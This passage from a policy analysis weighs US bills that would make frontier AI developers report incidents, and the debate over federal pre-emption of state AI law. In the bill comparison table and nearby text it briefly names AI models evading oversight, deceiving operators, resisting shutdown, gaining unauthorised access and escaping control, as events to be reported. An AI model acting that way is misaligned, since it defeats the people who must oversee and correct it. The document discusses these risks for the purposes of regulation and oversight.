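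CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. But the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It would require the six-monthly assessments only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Schruers' concern applies more to a broader duty that included deployers such as the grocery wholesaler, and those deployers would need lighter rules.

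Fixed rules can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, some dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Moran's bill handles this better, since the Commerce Department would set thresholds based partly on what models can do and could add new kinds of reportable event.

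Kupor argues that slowing American development wouldn't stop "other adversaries" from advancing the technology. That is a reasonable objection to a pause, but a reporting duty need not slow development much, and China has compulsory reporting rules of its own. Spying is a more serious concern, because a government file on what each American model can do would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to such files to officials with a specific need to know. Keeping full trajectories at the companies would also leave less for a spy to steal from the government.

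### Which premises the sides dispute

Supporters and opponents of a new law largely agree that providers hold evidence others can't get and that small failures can warn of larger ones. The federal agencies' voluntary guidance already asks companies to share near misses. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies will disclose enough by choice, whether governments can make good use of the reports, and whether a statute is worth its cost.

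OpenAI said on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, partly because it feared that AI could speed up its own development. Its support is fair evidence that a company of its size could afford to comply with such rules, though it does little to show that they would work. The next day, Anthropic offered to work with the industry on the pace of releases. The passages of its statement that The Straits Times quoted did not include a call for compulsory reporting.

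TechNet, an industry group, supports federal transparency rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks companies might welcome a national standard but not trust the FTC to write it, because critics accuse the agency of being politicised.

President Trump has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release (Breaking Defense, 2026). His administration's September plan for overseeing such models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that strong regulation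 would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

His task force sounded much stricter in October. It called reporting and repairing incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or way of checking compliance (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk), and its recommendations are due around February 2027. The administration seems to object less to reporting than to a new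 law requiring it.

Supporters of a legal duty doubt that companies' promises are enough. ARI and the other groups want compulsory audits and binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. GovAI argues that even existing compulsory systems don't reliably get incidents reported, investigated and used to improve safety across the industry. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Stanford researcher Daniel Ho wants lawmakers to combine tests before release with reports of harm afterwards, because testing "is not enough".

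EU lawmakers are arguing over gaps in an existing law. Benifei and three colleagues say it leaves Europeans "unprotected" during research and testing, and they regret that the EU shelved separate AI liability rules. A Commission spokesman calls the existing rules "fully fit for purpose".

### The bills before Congress

The table compares the two bills with the most detailed reporting duties, as their sponsors introduced them.

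| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat, with four others |
| Who must report | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations |
| Trigger | A model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive operators, resist shutdown or get unauthorised access; theft of weights; dangerous abilities; some near misses | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
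| Deadline | Seven days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, plus state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million for each day of a violation | $1 million for each day of a violation |
| Status | Introduced 25 June 2026, in committee | Introduced 23 July 2026, Trahan is rewriting it |

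Moran's office argued that the United States had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", according to Capitol Releases. He was the bill's only sponsor when it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

His near-miss clause covers an event only if it would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety and was prevented by something other than the developer's own safeguards, such as luck or a third party. This would keep the number of reports down, but developers wouldn't have to report an agent whose repeated attempts to cause such harm were blocked by their safeguards, unless another trigger applied.

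The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, borrows much of its wording from California's law. That law covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, but the bill covers any loss of control. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Members of the public could also submit reports, so DseWiki's moderator could have submitted one. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public.

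Several other proposals overlap with these. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements on some AI companies. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader measure. Its September drafts would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

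Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats with those majorities would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

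### Whether federal law should replace state rules

Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

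As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state law for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce a state bill on incident reporting, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The ban on new obligations could also block California's effort to widen its definition of a critical safety incident. States could still regulate deployers, so they could require the wholesaler to keep its agent's trajectories even if they couldn't impose new reporting duties on the model's developer.

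In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. ARI and the other groups want a similar federal minimum, and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association would leave national and international risks to the federal government and let states regulate AI use in areas they already oversee. Schruers says pre-emption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry needs one consistent standard.

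The case for consistent rules across states is stronger for incident reports than for most AI rules, because a company responding to an emergency shouldn't have to fill out a different form for each state. Congress could require states to accept one federal form while letting them add to the list of events that must be reported. The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this arrangement, since state attorneys general who opt in would receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

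Trahan's version would still need a way to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. A state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only after a death, would have a stricter deadline than the federal law but a much weaker trigger. Congress should have courts compare the deadline and the trigger separately, so that a state couldn't use a short deadline to preserve a definition that leaves out most incidents.
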